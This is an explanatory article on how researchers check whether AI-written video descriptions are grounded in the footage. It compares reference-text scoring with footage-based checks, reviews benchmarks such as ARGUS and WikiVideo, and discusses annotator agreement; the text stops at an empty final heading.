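# Checking whether AI descriptions of video are grounded in the footage

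## What does it mean for a description of a video to be grounded?

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images or video, sometimes with sound, and produces text. Given a news clip, it can write a caption, a summary or a short article. The description is grounded when someone who watched the clip could point to something they saw, heard or read on screen that supports each statement.

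Many descriptions fall short of this. In *VidOmni-Bench*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) had five models describe 500 videos and asked human annotators to check every sentence. Depending on the model, between 86% and 94% of the descriptions contained at least one incorrect sentence. The rate per sentence is more informative, because a long description is more likely to contain an error somewhere. In an average description, 24% of the sentences were incorrect for Google's Gemini 3 Flash and 45% for the open model video-SALMONN 2+.

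### How a model turns video into text

A VLM works from still frames that software samples from the video. For Qwen2.5-Omni, an open model from Alibaba, *Out of Sight, Still in Mind* (2026) reports a default of two frames per second and a maximum of 768 frames, enough for about six and a half minutes of video. For longer videos, the software spaces the 768 frames evenly, so a 90-minute film gets one frame roughly every seven seconds. A caption that stays on screen for two seconds can fall between two frames, in which case the model never receives it.

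The frames and the sound then go through encoders, networks that convert them into lists of numbers. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes a newer system in which a vision encoder handles the frames and an audio encoder produces one output for about every 160 milliseconds of sound. The system interleaves the two streams and adds written timestamps. A language model takes in this sequence and the user's request, then produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token is a likely continuation of the video data and the text so far.

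That procedure has no step that compares the finished sentence with the video. When the frames provide little evidence, the model can fill in details based on common patterns in language. *VideoLLM Benchmarks and Evaluation* (2025), a survey, lists this tendency to produce plausible text as one source of error, along with poor extraction of visual features, misleading context within the video, and a mismatch between how models represent images and language. The resulting mistakes include misidentified actions, events in the wrong order, skipped segments and invented scenes, as *SmartSight* (2025) notes.

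One way to test whether a model relies on expectation is to use footage in which something unusual happens. *Mitigating Video Hallucinations via Attention-Guided Representation Perturbation* (2026) uses the EventHallusion benchmark, which has 109 videos of rare events, 193 that mix rare and common events, and 95 paired with questions about events that never occur in them. A model that relies on what normally happens in such a scene will get these wrong.

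A model may describe a famous event using what it learned in training rather than what the footage shows. In *WIKIVIDEO*, Martin, Kriz and colleagues (2025) had a system write a short article from videos of the fire at Notre-Dame cathedral in Paris. They withheld the event's name from the language model that wrote the final text and told it to use no knowledge from outside the videos. The article still opened with the date, 15 April 2019. The researchers also wrote their own version by cutting Wikipedia's introduction down to the claims that the videos support, which removed the date. The model therefore most likely supplied the date from its training. The date is correct, so checking that a description is true does not establish that it is grounded.

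### Claims, references and scores

A sentence can be right in one part and wrong in another, so most methods check individual claims. A claim, also called a subclaim or atomic fact, is one small statement taken from a longer sentence that a person or model can judge as supported or not. From Wikipedia's opening sentence on the fire, Martin and colleagues drew claims such as "The fire broke out on 15 April 2019", "The fire broke out just before 18:20 CEST" and "The fire broke out in the roof space". A clip might support the third claim without showing whether the other two are true.

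The verifier is the person or model that decides whether a claim has support. A grounding judgement is the verdict people reach by watching the video.

Liu and Wan (2023), in *Models See Hallucinations*, gave an early definition of hallucination, the main kind of failure in video captions. A hallucination is text that contradicts the video or describes something that does not appear in it. An omission is something in the video that the description should have mentioned but did not. Liu and Wan told their annotators to ignore omissions and mark only errors. Other work counts both. For example, *NOAH* (2025) reports the share of captions with at least one hallucinated event and, separately, the share with at least one omitted event.

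Watching video takes time, and running a model over it takes computing power, so researchers often check a description against a reference text instead. A reference text is a caption, article or list of facts that people wrote or approved, used in place of the video. A text-only check compares the description with the reference text without consulting the video.

The two kinds of check share a formula. Martin, Walden and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing Through the MiRAGE*, define precision as

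precision(C, R) = (1 / |C|) × Σ s(c, R)

Here C is the set of claims in the description, |C| is its size, and R is the evidence. The term s(c, R) is 1 if the verifier finds that R supports claim c and 0 if not, though some verifiers give values in between. If R is the video, or a set of videos about the event, the result is precision against the footage, which the MiRAGE paper calls Collection Precision. If R is a reference text, the result is precision against the reference.

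Coverage, also called recall, is the share of the facts in the reference that the description includes. A model that wrote only "There was a fire" would have perfect precision and almost no coverage.

### Grounded, true, in the reference, relevant

*Unified Multimodal Uncertain Inference* (2026) gives the clearest statement of a verifier's task, which is to estimate the probability that a claim is true "given only the presented evidence, rather than its real-world truth". A claim that sounds likely in general but has no support in the video should get a low score.

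A verifier can use some background knowledge to check whether a description is grounded. The paper's annotators could use general knowledge and look up maps or landmarks, but could not search for facts that would directly confirm or deny a claim. For videos of the 2022 Senate election in Georgia, they could look up when the United States holds elections but not who won. The rule allows knowledge a viewer needs to interpret what is on screen, but not knowledge of how the event turned out. Under this rule, an annotator may recognise Notre-Dame from its shape but must get the date of the fire from the clip.

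Suppose a clip filmed from outside Notre-Dame shows the cathedral on fire, smoke drifting across nearby trees, the spire falling, and both bell towers still standing at the end. The clip and the four claims below are made-up examples. The reference is the Notre-Dame article that Martin and colleagues wrote for WikiVideo.

| Constructed claim | Type | Text-only check | Check against the footage |
|---|---|---|---|
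| The spire collapsed. | Visible, and in the reference article | Accepts | Accepts |
| Smoke hid some of the trees near the cathedral. | Visible, but absent from the reference article | Rejects | Accepts |
| The fire injured three emergency workers. | True, but not shown | Rejects | Rejects |
| Both bell towers collapsed. | False | Rejects | Rejects |

A description made of these four claims has a precision of 25% against the reference and 50% against the footage. The whole difference comes from the smoke and the trees, which the reference article does not mention.

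Neither check distinguishes the true claim about injured workers from the false one about fallen towers. Some benchmarks do, including VideoHallucer, which *Mitigating Video Hallucinations via Attention-Guided Representation Perturbation* also uses. VideoHallucer separates intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the video, from extrinsic ones, which the video neither confirms nor rules out. It then divides the extrinsic ones into factual and non-factual. The claim about the workers would be extrinsic and factual, while the claim about the towers would be intrinsic, because the clip shows them standing. A claim can also be false even though the clip supports it, as when someone reposts old footage as new.

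Which claims a text-only check accepts depends on the reference it uses. The Wikipedia introduction that Martin and colleagues started from mentions the injured workers, but their version leaves them out. With the original introduction as the reference, a text-only check would accept the spire and the injured workers and reject the smoke and the towers. Its precision would be 50%, the same as for a check against the footage, but the two checks would give different results for two of the four claims. Matching scores are therefore weak evidence that two methods accept the same claims.

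Even the trimmed article can mislead about a single clip. It keeps a Wikipedia claim if any video about the event supports it, and WikiVideo averages nearly eight videos per event. For example, the article includes the claim that the altar suffered little or no damage. A text-only check would accept that claim in a description of the constructed clip, even though the clip never shows the inside of the building.

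Relevance depends on the reader. Someone searching an archive for a particular shot might want to know about the trees, but someone who wants an encyclopedia article has no use for them. Martin and colleagues call this kind of detail, in one model's description of the fire, too granular for such an article. A text-only check partly measures relevance, because the writers of a reference leave out what they consider unimportant. In the MiRAGE paper, Martin and colleagues accept this for rating an article as a whole, since an article should stick to its subject, but consider it a fault for checking citations, where all that matters is whether the cited video supports the claim.

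The two checks can also differ in strictness. For the text-only check in the MiRAGE study, annotators accepted a claim only if the other text confirmed it beyond reasonable doubt and without outside knowledge. For the check against the footage, they followed the WikiVideo instructions, which ask for high confidence and allow common knowledge. In an example from those instructions, a shot of the Eiffel Tower is enough to support the claim that an event took place in France. An article that mentioned the tower but never named the country would not be enough under the text-only rules.

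### Evidence in pictures, sound and on-screen text

A description of a video can be grounded in its sound as well as in what is visible. The WikiVideo instructions list three kinds of support. Visual support is anything on screen other than text, including maps and still images. Audio support includes speech and other sounds. For example, fire engine sirens support the claim that emergency responders went to the scene. Text support includes news banners, subtitles, street signs and the lettering on a police officer's back.

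Pictures often support fewer claims than on-screen text or sound. WikiVideo has an average of 51.1 claims per event, of which on-screen text supports 28.5, sound 25.0 and pictures 18.3. These figures overlap because one claim can have several kinds of support, and 13.0 claims have all three. The claims come from Wikipedia introductions, which are full of names, dates and numbers that a banner or a newsreader can convey but a shot of a building cannot. For example, the Notre-Dame article includes the claim that President Emmanuel Macron set a deadline for the restoration, which no picture of the fire could establish. Pictures would presumably contribute more than text or sound for claims about clothing or movement.

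What counts as support also depends on what the verifier receives. Pipal, Vogel and Wack (2026) point out in *What Does the Model See?* that a transcript keeps a video's words but not its picture, that software for reading on-screen text recovers headlines but no music, and that a few sampled frames may miss a brief prompt or end card. A model can also fail to use a signal it receives. Two of the models they tested, both from Google's Gemma family, could transcribe English speech when prompted but rarely identified music.

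Human verifiers can also miss evidence in a video. WikiVideo instructed its annotators to ignore speech and text in languages they did not know, so an annotator who spoke no French would mark a fact as unsupported if a newsreader gave it only in French.

A text-only check will reject some accurate claims because written references leave out some of what the camera records. The footage contains the missing details, but a verifier has to find and interpret them when they are distant, half hidden by smoke or on screen for a second. The annotators for *Unified Multimodal Uncertain Inference* used a band of 40–60% for footage that suggests a claim is true but isn't clear enough to confirm it. A verifier who must answer yes or no has to either accept or reject such a claim.

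## Why do written references mark correct visual details as wrong?

The simplest text-only checks count the words that a description shares with its reference. ROUGE, a family of scores first developed for text summaries, measures how many words or short word sequences two texts share. Suppose a reference reads "The fire destroyed the spire of the cathedral". The false sentence "The fire spared the spire of the cathedral" shares seven of its eight words with the reference, while the accurate sentence "Flames brought down the church's steeple" shares only "the". ROUGE therefore scores the false sentence much higher. *Vript* (2024), which introduced a dataset of detailed video captions, argues against word matching because it does not test whether a caption gets the objects and actions right.

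BERTScore compares embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model assigns to words in context. It can score "steeple" and "spire" as similar because they are close in meaning, but it may also score "destroyed" and "spared" as similar because they occur in similar sentences. *MovieRecapsQA* (Shaar, Thymes and colleagues, 2026) applied both kinds of score to seven models' answers to questions about films. The models' averages ran from 0.22 to 0.28 on ROUGE-L, a version of ROUGE, and from 0.63 to 0.69 on BERTScore, so neither score separated the models by much. Five people who answered a sample of 118 questions averaged 0.16 on ROUGE-L, below every model, and 0.88 on BERTScore, above every model.

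Textual entailment is a stricter comparison in which a verifier, usually a language model, classifies a statement as following from the reference, contradicting it, or doing neither. This catches the difference between "destroyed" and "spared", but the verifier still has no evidence about details the reference does not mention.

### How ARGUS scores a caption

*ARGUS* (Rawal, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that uses textual entailment to evaluate video captions. It has 500 clips, averaging 26 seconds, each with a long reference caption. Most of the captions come from an earlier dataset, in which people corrected first drafts by OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers wrote the captions for 40 clips themselves.

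The model being tested receives frames from the clip, usually 16, and a request to describe the video in great detail. GPT-4o then reads the model's caption and the reference, without the video, and labels each sentence of the caption entailed, contradictory or undetermined. It also records whether the sentence is a summary, a visual description or an action, and which line of the reference supports it. ARGUS checks whole sentences, so one unsupported detail can make an otherwise correct sentence fail.

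GPT-4o is instructed to allow for some omissions in the reference. If the model writes that the lighting stayed the same and the reference does not mention lighting, the sentence counts as entailed, because the reference is assumed to mention any change. Obvious attributes, such as the large size of an aeroplane, also count as entailed. Other details that the reference neither supports nor contradicts count as undetermined.

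A contradictory sentence costs 1, and so does an undetermined one. An entailed sentence costs nothing, though actions told in the wrong order add a penalty of 0.1 for each reversed pair. The hallucination cost is then

100 × total cost / ((n − d) + 0.1 × d(d − 1)/2)

where n is the number of sentences and d is the number of entailed actions. Take a caption of ten sentences with three unsupported sentences, four entailed actions in the right order and three other entailed sentences. Its cost is 3 divided by 6.6, or 45%, although only 30% of its sentences lack support. The figure is therefore not the share of sentences that are wrong, even before any question about the reference. For the omission cost, GPT-4o swaps the two captions and checks whether each sentence of the reference follows from the model's.

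Among the 23 models that Rawal and colleagues tested, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest hallucination cost, at 41%. GPT-4o's was about 44%, Gemini 2.0 Pro's was 48%, and the highest was 80%, for the four-billion-parameter version of InternVL2. Most models had a higher omission cost than hallucination cost. A version of the open model LLaVA-NeXT-Video that was further trained on preferences between answers had a hallucination cost of 45%, close to GPT-4o's, but an omission cost of 85%. Rawal and colleagues suggest that it leaves out details it might get wrong.

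These models date from early 2025 or earlier, but the benchmark is still in use. *Beneath the Scores* (2026) compares it with other hallucination tests and describes it as a useful signal of both hallucination and omission.

Rawal and colleagues also checked whether the choice of judge matters. On 50 clips, they compared GPT-4o's ranking of the models with rankings from four other language models and found correlations of 0.92 or higher, so a quirk of GPT-4o probably doesn't explain the results. But all five judges used the same references, so none could recognise a correct detail that a reference left out.

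### How the more accurate caption can lose

We can compare two made-up captions of the same clip, one detailed and one cautious. We assume the reference contains no errors, so the footage supports every claim the reference supports.

| | Detailed caption | Cautious caption |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 20 | 8 |
| Claims visible in the footage | 17 | 6 |
| Claims in the reference | 6 | 5 |
| Precision against the footage | 85% | 75% |
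| Precision against the reference | 30% | 62.5% |

The detailed caption is more accurate than the cautious one, but the text-only check gives it less than half the score. The check rejects 14 claims from the detailed caption, 11 of which are correct, and three from the cautious caption, one of which is correct.

Under the same assumption, the two kinds of precision have a simple relation:

precision against the reference = precision against the footage × share of the visible claims that the reference includes

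The detailed caption scores 0.85 × 6/17, or 0.30, and the cautious one scores 0.75 × 5/6, or 0.625. The first factor is accuracy, and the second measures how closely the model's choice of details matches the reference writer's. When captions differ more on the second factor than on accuracy, the less accurate caption can score higher.

Adding coverage to the score does not necessarily help. If the reference contains ten facts, the detailed caption covers six of them and the cautious one covers five. The detailed caption still scores lower on F1, the harmonic mean of precision and coverage, with 40% compared to 56% for the cautious one.

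A text-only check marks correct visual details as wrong because it treats whatever the reference omits as false. In the MiRAGE paper, Martin and colleagues acknowledge that human-written references are never exhaustive and that scores based on them therefore penalise correct claims.

A model can score higher against a written reference by leaving out correct details. Suppose the detailed caption dropped the 11 correct details that the reference lacks and kept its three errors. Six of its nine remaining claims would be in the reference, so its precision against the reference would rise from 30% to 67%, while its precision against the footage would fall from 85% to 67%. A developer who used the text-only score to choose between models, or to train one, would reward this omission.

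### Evidence from real captions

The made-up figures show that a reversal is possible. It is harder to establish how often correct details get rejected in practice, because someone has to check the video. Rawal and colleagues did this on a small scale by showing 26 graduate students the clips with GPT-4o's verdict on each sentence and asking whether they agreed. The students reviewed three or four clips each on average and agreed with 91% of the verdicts.

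When the students disagreed with GPT-4o, they usually thought it had been too strict. *ARGUS* (2025) reports in its appendix that they thought GPT-4o had wrongly marked about 8% of all sentences as hallucinations, mostly visual descriptions, and had wrongly accepted less than 1%. By their judgement, more than 8% of the hallucination labels were wrong, because only some of the sentences had that label. If GPT-4o had flagged 40% of the sentences they saw, for example, one flag in five would have been wrong. The students also saw GPT-4o's verdict before giving their own, which may have nudged them towards agreeing with it.

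Rawal and colleagues regard the imbalance as an advantage for high-stakes uses, since a sentence that passes is very likely to be correct. This is a fair argument for trusting the sentences that pass, but a weaker one for using the results to compare models, because a model that describes more of the background will be wrongly flagged more often.

About two-thirds of the hallucination errors in ARGUS are undetermined and one-third are contradictions. An undetermined sentence might describe something in plain view that the reference leaves out, so the labels alone do not support the appendix's conclusion that models mostly fabricate content instead of contradicting the video. The undetermined share also rises as models improve, possibly because better models describe more of the visible details that the reference writers skipped.

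Correct details can also lower the score of a model that describes one chosen person or object. Lian, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Describe Anything*, built such a model and tested it on VideoRefer-Bench, where GPT-4o compares a description with a reference caption and scores several qualities out of 5, including freedom from hallucination. In one clip, the reference describes a man with short black hair and a black jacket who seems to be reporting the news. The model described his clasped hands, gestures and changing expression. GPT-4o gave it 1 for freedom from hallucination because the reference mentions no gestures or expressions. Lian and colleagues say these details are correct, so the score is invalid.

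The example is less clear-cut than they suggest. Their model also wrote that the man was wearing a denim shirt, where the reference has a black jacket. They do not discuss this conflict, which might have justified some deduction, although GPT-4o's explanation does not mention clothing. They also do not report how often correct details lowered the score.

Their results table illustrates the incentive better. A model called Elysium got the highest score for avoiding hallucination, 3.59, but scored 0.30 for describing appearance and 0.02 for describing change over time. GPT-4o scored 3.31 and 3.11 on those two qualities but 2.43 for avoiding hallucination. Lian and colleagues' own model rose from 2.58 to 3.09 for avoiding hallucination after training on data from the same source as the benchmark. The score can't show whether the model learned which details the reference writers tend to include,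 as Lian and colleagues suspect, or made fewer real errors.

However, longer captions also contain more real mistakes, so a low score for a long caption is not always unfair. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Omni-Captioner* that as captions from Gemini 2.5 Pro grew longer, they captured more correct details but also got a larger proportion of the details they mentioned wrong. The reference penalty can distort a ranking without determining it. On ARGUS, shorter captions did not generally score better. Across its 23 models, those with a low hallucination cost also tended to have a low omission cost (a correlation of 0.65), and caption length was only weakly related to hallucination cost (0.32).

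### The WikiVideo articles

WikiVideo, the benchmark of articles drawn from several videos, seems to be a striking example. Martin and colleagues had models summarise each video about an event. In one condition, they joined the summaries end to end. In another, a language model merged them into an article, aided by a reasoning model that could request further details from the videos. They compared both outputs with the human-written article.

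With summaries from the model Qwen2.5-VL, the joined text scored 11.3 on ROUGE-1, which counts matching single words, and the merged article scored 34.0. On AlignScore, which uses a trained model to estimate whether two texts agree factually, they scored 8.0 and 14.3. Yet when Martin and colleagues read the individual summaries, they found mostly accurate descriptions of scenes and notable objects. Their sample merged article, the Notre-Dame one that opened with the date, contained details that were not in the videos.

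Length could explain much of the ROUGE gap. The published summary of one Notre-Dame video is 100 words long, so with nearly eight videos per event, the joined summaries might run to about 765 words. The reference articles average 118 tokens. ROUGE-1 is reported as an F1 score, which is twice the number of shared words divided by the combined length of the two texts. Treating tokens as words, a joined text that contained every word of the reference would score only 2 × 118 / (765 + 118), or about 27%, which is lower than the merged articles scored. The merged articles averaged about 206 tokens, so their maximum score is about 73%.

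The gap is much narrower on a measure that compares extracted answers to set questions about each event, where the joined summaries score 23.7 and the articles score 30.8. Shorter text does not always score higher. When Martin and colleagues added transcripts of the audio, the articles shrank to about 164 tokens and their ROUGE-1 score fell to 32.1.

Problems with relevance and style probably lower the score too. Eight summaries of the same fire repeat one another and dwell on smoke and drama, so an encyclopedia article made of them would deserve some of its low score. The experiment shows that mostly accurate text can score badly against a reference, but not how much of the loss comes from correct details that the reference omits, because nobody checked the joined texts claim by claim against the videos.

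### Attempts to repair the reference

One response is to write longer references, as *Vript* does for its hallucination test by replacing the short captions of older benchmarks with detailed ones. This should reduce wrongful rejections, but a reference has to be very thorough before the scores rank captions correctly. In the made-up example, if the reference included all six of the cautious caption's visible claims, that caption would score 75%, and the detailed caption would need 16 of its 17 visible claims in the reference to beat it. ARGUS suggests that length alone is not enough. Its references average 477 tokens, about twice the length of the models' captions, yet the students still found correct sentences among the supposed hallucinations. The appendix gives the example of a flower in the background that the reference's writer did not mention.

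Another option is to stop counting undetermined claims as errors and report them separately as "not stated". ARGUS already collects the label this would need. But many claims would then get no verdict, and an invented dog in the corner of the frame would get the same label as a real one. Suppose the reference contradicts one of the errors in each made-up caption and does not mention the others. The detailed caption then has six supported claims, one contradicted claim and 13 that are not stated, so its true precision could be from 30% to 95%. For the cautious caption the range is 62.5% to 87.5%. The ranges overlap, so the check cannot rank the captions.

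Lian and colleagues used prepared questions instead of reference captions in their own benchmark, DLC-Bench. Models helped to draft the 892 questions, and people checked them. Some are about a detail that the description should contain, such as the position of a stove's control panel. The description gains a point for getting the detail right, loses one for getting it wrong and gets nothing for leaving it out. Other questions are about details that are absent from the chosen object, and the description is rewarded for not mentioning them. A language model answers the questions from the description alone. Descriptions no longer lose points for correct extra details, but they also lose none for invented details that no question covers. The benchmark also uses only still images, so it does not test whether a model describes movement or the order of events correctly.

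*Putting Captions to the Test* (2026) applies the approach to video. Its benchmark, CapQuiz, scores a caption by how well it helps answer human-verified multiple-choice questions. The paper reports that these scores match human judgements much better than existing measures do. The scores still reflect only the parts of a caption that are relevant to the questions.

Ma and colleagues use a fill-in-the-blank version called Omni-Cloze, with about 70,000 blanks for 2,000 clips. A language model reads the caption under test and chooses a word or phrase for each blank in a prepared passage, or "Not Given" if the caption lacks the information. This usefully separates the caption's omissions from its errors, but it doesn't solve the problem with references, which is that the prepared text has gaps too. If a caption mentions a red bicycle that appears nowhere in the passage, no blank covers it, so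 the test cannot establish whether the bicycle was real.

The choice of blanks may also favour some models. Ma and colleagues' own model got 56.4% of the blanks right, against 43.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They trained it on captions from the same automated process that produced the test passages, though people corrected the test passages. Part of its lead could come from learning which details that process tends to record. Omni-Cloze accuracy correlates with human preferences at 0.91, but the raters were judging how detailed the captions were, so the correlation is weak evidence about hallucination.

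### Fact lists and relevance

Checking an answer against a list of facts gives a model more freedom of wording than checking it against a single reference answer. For MovieRecapsQA, a benchmark of 8,231 questions about 60 films, Shaar and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to extract facts from the narration of YouTube videos that retell a film in about 11 minutes. A smaller model, GPT-4.1 mini, compares the claims in each answer with the facts for that question and with the subtitles, then scores the answer out of 5 for factuality and relevance.

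This did better than comparing answers with one reference answer. On a scale from 0 to 3 for agreement with the reference answer, people averaged 0.98, level with the weakest model and below the other six. On factuality, people averaged 4.01 and the best model, GPT-4o, averaged 3.99. The comparison is approximate because people answered only the sample of 118 questions, while the models answered all of them. Still, it seems unlikely that people who had watched the clips were less accurate than nearly every model.

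The fact list in Shaar and colleagues' method is a reference text, although they call the method reference-free because it needs no model answer. GPT-4.1 mini does not see the film. The list has 16,462 facts for 8,231 questions, an average of two per question. An answer that mentions the colour of a character's coat may get no credit for that detail if the narrator did not mention the coat.

The scoring may help explain one of the study's more surprising results. The commercial models scored higher on factuality when they received only the dialogue. Even on questions about visual content, their average rose by 0.73 from 3.15. Shaar and colleagues conclude that the models extract little useful information from the frames and that the pictures disrupt their answers. But a model that answers from the subtitles makes claims that the judge can check in those same subtitles, while a model that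 describes the frames may mention things that neither the subtitles nor the facts contain. The open models gained only 0.02 on the same questions, so any such effect was not uniform. Checking a sample of the rejected claims against the film would show how much of the difference is real.

There is also a case for keeping the reference as it is. Martin and colleagues argue in the MiRAGE paper that an article should stick to its subject, and this defence is strongest when the reference writers and the eventual readers want the same things. For a blind viewer who wants to know what is on screen, a score that marks down correct details would be misleading. Shaar and colleagues' separate mark for relevance is a better model here, because a single precision score gives an unwanted detail and a false one the same zero. An editor could keep or cut the detailed caption's 11 extra details, depending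 on space, but would have to correct its three errors.

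## Why do people find visual claims hard to judge?

Checking a description against the footage avoids the gaps in written references, but someone has to decide what the footage shows. Researchers test automatic verifiers by comparing their verdicts with human ones, so any mistake or arbitrary choice in the human verdicts affects the verifiers' scores.

### How people labelled WikiVideo

For WikiVideo, Martin and colleagues started with 58 events that had both English-language videos and an English Wikipedia article. A language model split each sentence of the article's introduction into claims, and three of the researchers corrected the results by hand. They separated facts that the model had combined, so "located in Paris, France" became one claim about the city and another about the country. They also removed facts that the model had added, even true ones. In an example from their instructions,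 the model claims that the 2016 short-track speed skating championship was the 41st, and annotators must remove this claim because the original sentence does not give the number.

Even splitting a sentence into claims left room for disagreement. One Wikipedia sentence reports that investigators in 2020 believed either a cigarette or an electrical short circuit had started the Notre-Dame fire. The researchers' notes list that sentence's claims in three different ways, with four, five and six entries. Precision is the share of claims that are supported, so an unsupported sentence lowers a description's score more when the annotator splits it into six claims than into four.

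Annotators then watched each video and marked whether its picture, sound or on-screen text supported each claim. They could choose any combination of the three, or "none", which covered both videos that contradicted the claim and those that were irrelevant to it. The researchers later dropped six events that had too few supported claims for an article, which left 52 events and 398 videos.

Martin and colleagues first tried to hire annotators through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They revised the instructions several times and recruited workers with the site's "Masters" qualification, but the workers still struggled to label claims consistently. The researchers suspect this was because many claims require specialist or general knowledge and because raw footage of an unfolding event is often ambiguous. They report no agreement figures for these workers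 and did not test either explanation, so haste or unclear instructions may also have contributed.

They turned to expert annotators, who reached an overall agreement of 0.767 in a pilot. This figure is Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for the agreement that people would reach by chance:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two annotators judge 100 claims and disagree on 10. If each accepts 50 claims, chance alone would make them disagree about 50% of the time, so alpha is about 0.80. If each accepts only 10, chance would make them disagree about 18% of the time, and alpha falls to about 0.44. Alpha is lower in the second case because two people who reject nearly everything would mostly agree by chance.

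The pilot's results differ greatly by type of evidence:

| What annotators decided | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|
| Whether the picture supports the claim | 0.446 |
| Whether the sound supports it | 0.780 |
| Whether on-screen text supports it | 0.722 |
| Whether nothing in the video supports it | 0.682 |
| Overall | 0.767 |

Annotators agreed much less about whether pictures supported a claim than about whether sound or text did. Picture support is rarer, which can lower alpha, the measure of agreement, but probably not by this much. In the finished dataset, pictures support 36% of the claims about an average event and sound supports 49%. If annotators had disagreed equally often about both in the pilot, alpha for pictures would be about 0.76 at those rates. The rates for single videos might differ more.

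The alpha of 0.682 for "nothing in the video supports it" is the best guide to how well annotators agreed on whether a claim is grounded. They had to choose either "none" or at least one kind of support, so a disagreement about "none" is a disagreement about whether the video supports the claim at all. A common rule of thumb asks for an alpha of 0.8 for firm conclusions and at least 0.667 for tentative ones. Agreement on grounding just reaches the lower threshold, while agreement on pictures falls below it.

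However, people might agree more often about claims that are better suited to pictures than those from Wikipedia, such as whether a man is wearing a red shirt.

### What makes a claim hard to judge

Many claims name a person or place that the picture does not identify. One example in the WikiVideo instructions is the claim that Dominguez hit a home run. Martin and colleagues accept the picture as support because viewers can see him swing and the ball land in the stands. But a viewer who doesn't recognise the player can confirm only that some batter hit a home run. Martin and colleagues also accept an unlabelled map as support for the claim that Texas borders Mexico, because they consider the outlines common knowledge, but an annotator who grew up elsewhere may not recognise them.

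Causes and intentions are harder still, because a camera records what happens but not why. Footage of a burning roof cannot establish whether a cigarette started the fire. Other footage might show a firefighter running towards a crowd, but not whether the firefighter wants to warn people or find a colleague. Some causal claims are easy to reject, such as an example from Kim and colleagues in which a caption attributes rain to people opening their umbrellas. Plausible ones are harder to judge, because someone who sees flames around a spire and then sees it fall will probably accept that the fire brought it down, although the footage shows only that one event followed the other.

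Checking claims about counts, order and frequency can require watching most of the video. To check that someone jumped three times, an annotator has to find three jumps and make sure there wasn't a fourth. Using a sample of 30 videos from VidOmni-Bench, Kim and colleagues estimated that the segments needed to check a caption's sentences make up 54% of the running time. With long videos, annotators also have to decide what a sentence refers to. Some models repeat a sentence after the video has moved on to a new event. Kim and colleagues had annotators judge the first occurrence on its merits and mark the later ones incorrect. Without this rule, an annotator could reasonably mark every copy correct, since the event did happen.

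People also find it hard to confirm that something did not happen. For example, WikiVideo's source material includes the claim that Notre-Dame held no Christmas Mass in 2019, which no clip of the cathedral fire could show. Other claims are implicitly negative. "Dominguez hit the last home run of his career", an example from the WikiVideo instructions, implies that he never hit another. Annotators should mark it unsupported, because a video of one home run cannot show that.

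Showing that a video lacks the evidence for a claim takes more work than finding that evidence. In *MiniVer-V* (2026), a benchmark for checking claims about short videos, annotators picked the smallest set of evidence that justified each verdict. Supported claims needed an average of 3.25 pieces of evidence, and refuted claims needed 3.69. Claims that the evidence could not settle needed 4.58, often from a combination of picture, sound and text.

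Vague wording causes disagreement even when everyone sees the same thing. One model summary of the Notre-Dame footage calls the scene "both dramatic and tragic". Most people would probably agree with "tragic", but the word expresses a reaction to the fire, and nothing on screen confirms or refutes it. Wikipedia's introduction is more sober, but it describes the cathedral's upper walls as "severely damaged", and annotators may differ on how much damage is severe.

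*Out of Sight, Out of Mind?* (2026), a study of AI-generated videos, found that people and automatic verifiers disagreed on questions such as whether a mattress had fully deflated, whether a room was dark enough for the lights to be off, and whether a small physical inconsistency was serious enough to fail a video. People often disagreed with one another about the same videos. The paper attributes these disagreements mainly to the task itself and only occasionally to errors by the verifiers. This is persuasive for a half-deflated mattress, because looking more carefully would not show how flat it must be to count as fully deflated.

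Finally, some evidence suggests a claim without confirming it. Sirens suggest that emergency responders went to the scene, but a fire engine could be going somewhere else. A clip that begins with the whole roof in flames makes it likely that the fire broke out in the roof space, but it doesn't show the fire starting. WikiVideo's standard of high confidence depends on what a normal person could confidently infer, and two careful annotators can apply it and reach different verdicts.

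### Why text is easier to check

A verifier can read every sentence of a written document, and the writer has already done much of the interpretation by naming the people, counting the injured and stating the cause. A verifier who works from footage has to do that interpretation themselves.

A video does not come with a complete list of everything it shows. A single frame with 20 objects has 190 pairs of objects whose relative positions someone could describe. Each object also has a colour, a shape and perhaps a movement, and any of these can change in the next frame. People can still check a particular claim by looking for the relevant evidence, but measures that depend on a complete list are hard to apply.

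One such measure comes from RAGAS, a set of scores for text that a model writes from retrieved documents. It is the share of a document's sentences that are essential for answering a question. In the MiRAGE paper, Martin and colleagues tried to adapt this score to video. They could extract observations relevant to the question, but they had no total number of observations to divide by, so they used a detailed summary of the video from a vision-language model instead. A wordier summary would then lower the score for the same video. They conclude that extracting every observation from a video isn't feasible.

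Coverage has the same problem, because calculating what share of a video's facts a description includes requires a list of those facts. Martin and colleagues therefore measure coverage only against a written reference, although they can measure precision against the footage. Omissions are also harder to define than hallucinations, because every description omits nearly everything in a video and someone has to decide which omissions matter.

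People also disagree about text. *VISTA* (2025) studied claims in conversations with AI assistants. When two annotators listed the claims in a reply, an average of 75% of the claims that either of them listed appeared on both lists. The annotators' agreed labels also differed from those in existing datasets in 26.4% of turns. Most of these were turns that *VISTA*'s annotators found unverifiable but the original dataset had marked verifiable. They made up about 23% of all turns, so people may disagree about whether a claim can be checked.

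These figures aren't directly comparable with WikiVideo's, because the 26.4% compares two sets of labels produced under different rules, while WikiVideo's alpha compares people who followed the same rules. The WikiVideo pilot offers a fairer comparison because the same annotators judged both the on-screen text and the pictures behind it. Their alpha for text was 0.722, well above the 0.446 for pictures, but they still disagreed about the text in many cases.

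Agreement about video can be higher. In *MiniVer-V*, a second reviewer labelled a random subset of the claims and agreed with the original labels at 0.82 on Cohen's kappa, another measure that corrects for chance. The benchmark provides an average of 28.3 pieces of evidence per claim. If the reviewers worked from that evidence, their task was closer to checking a document than to searching raw footage. That might partly explain the high agreement, as might the short length of the videos.

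### What each remedy hides

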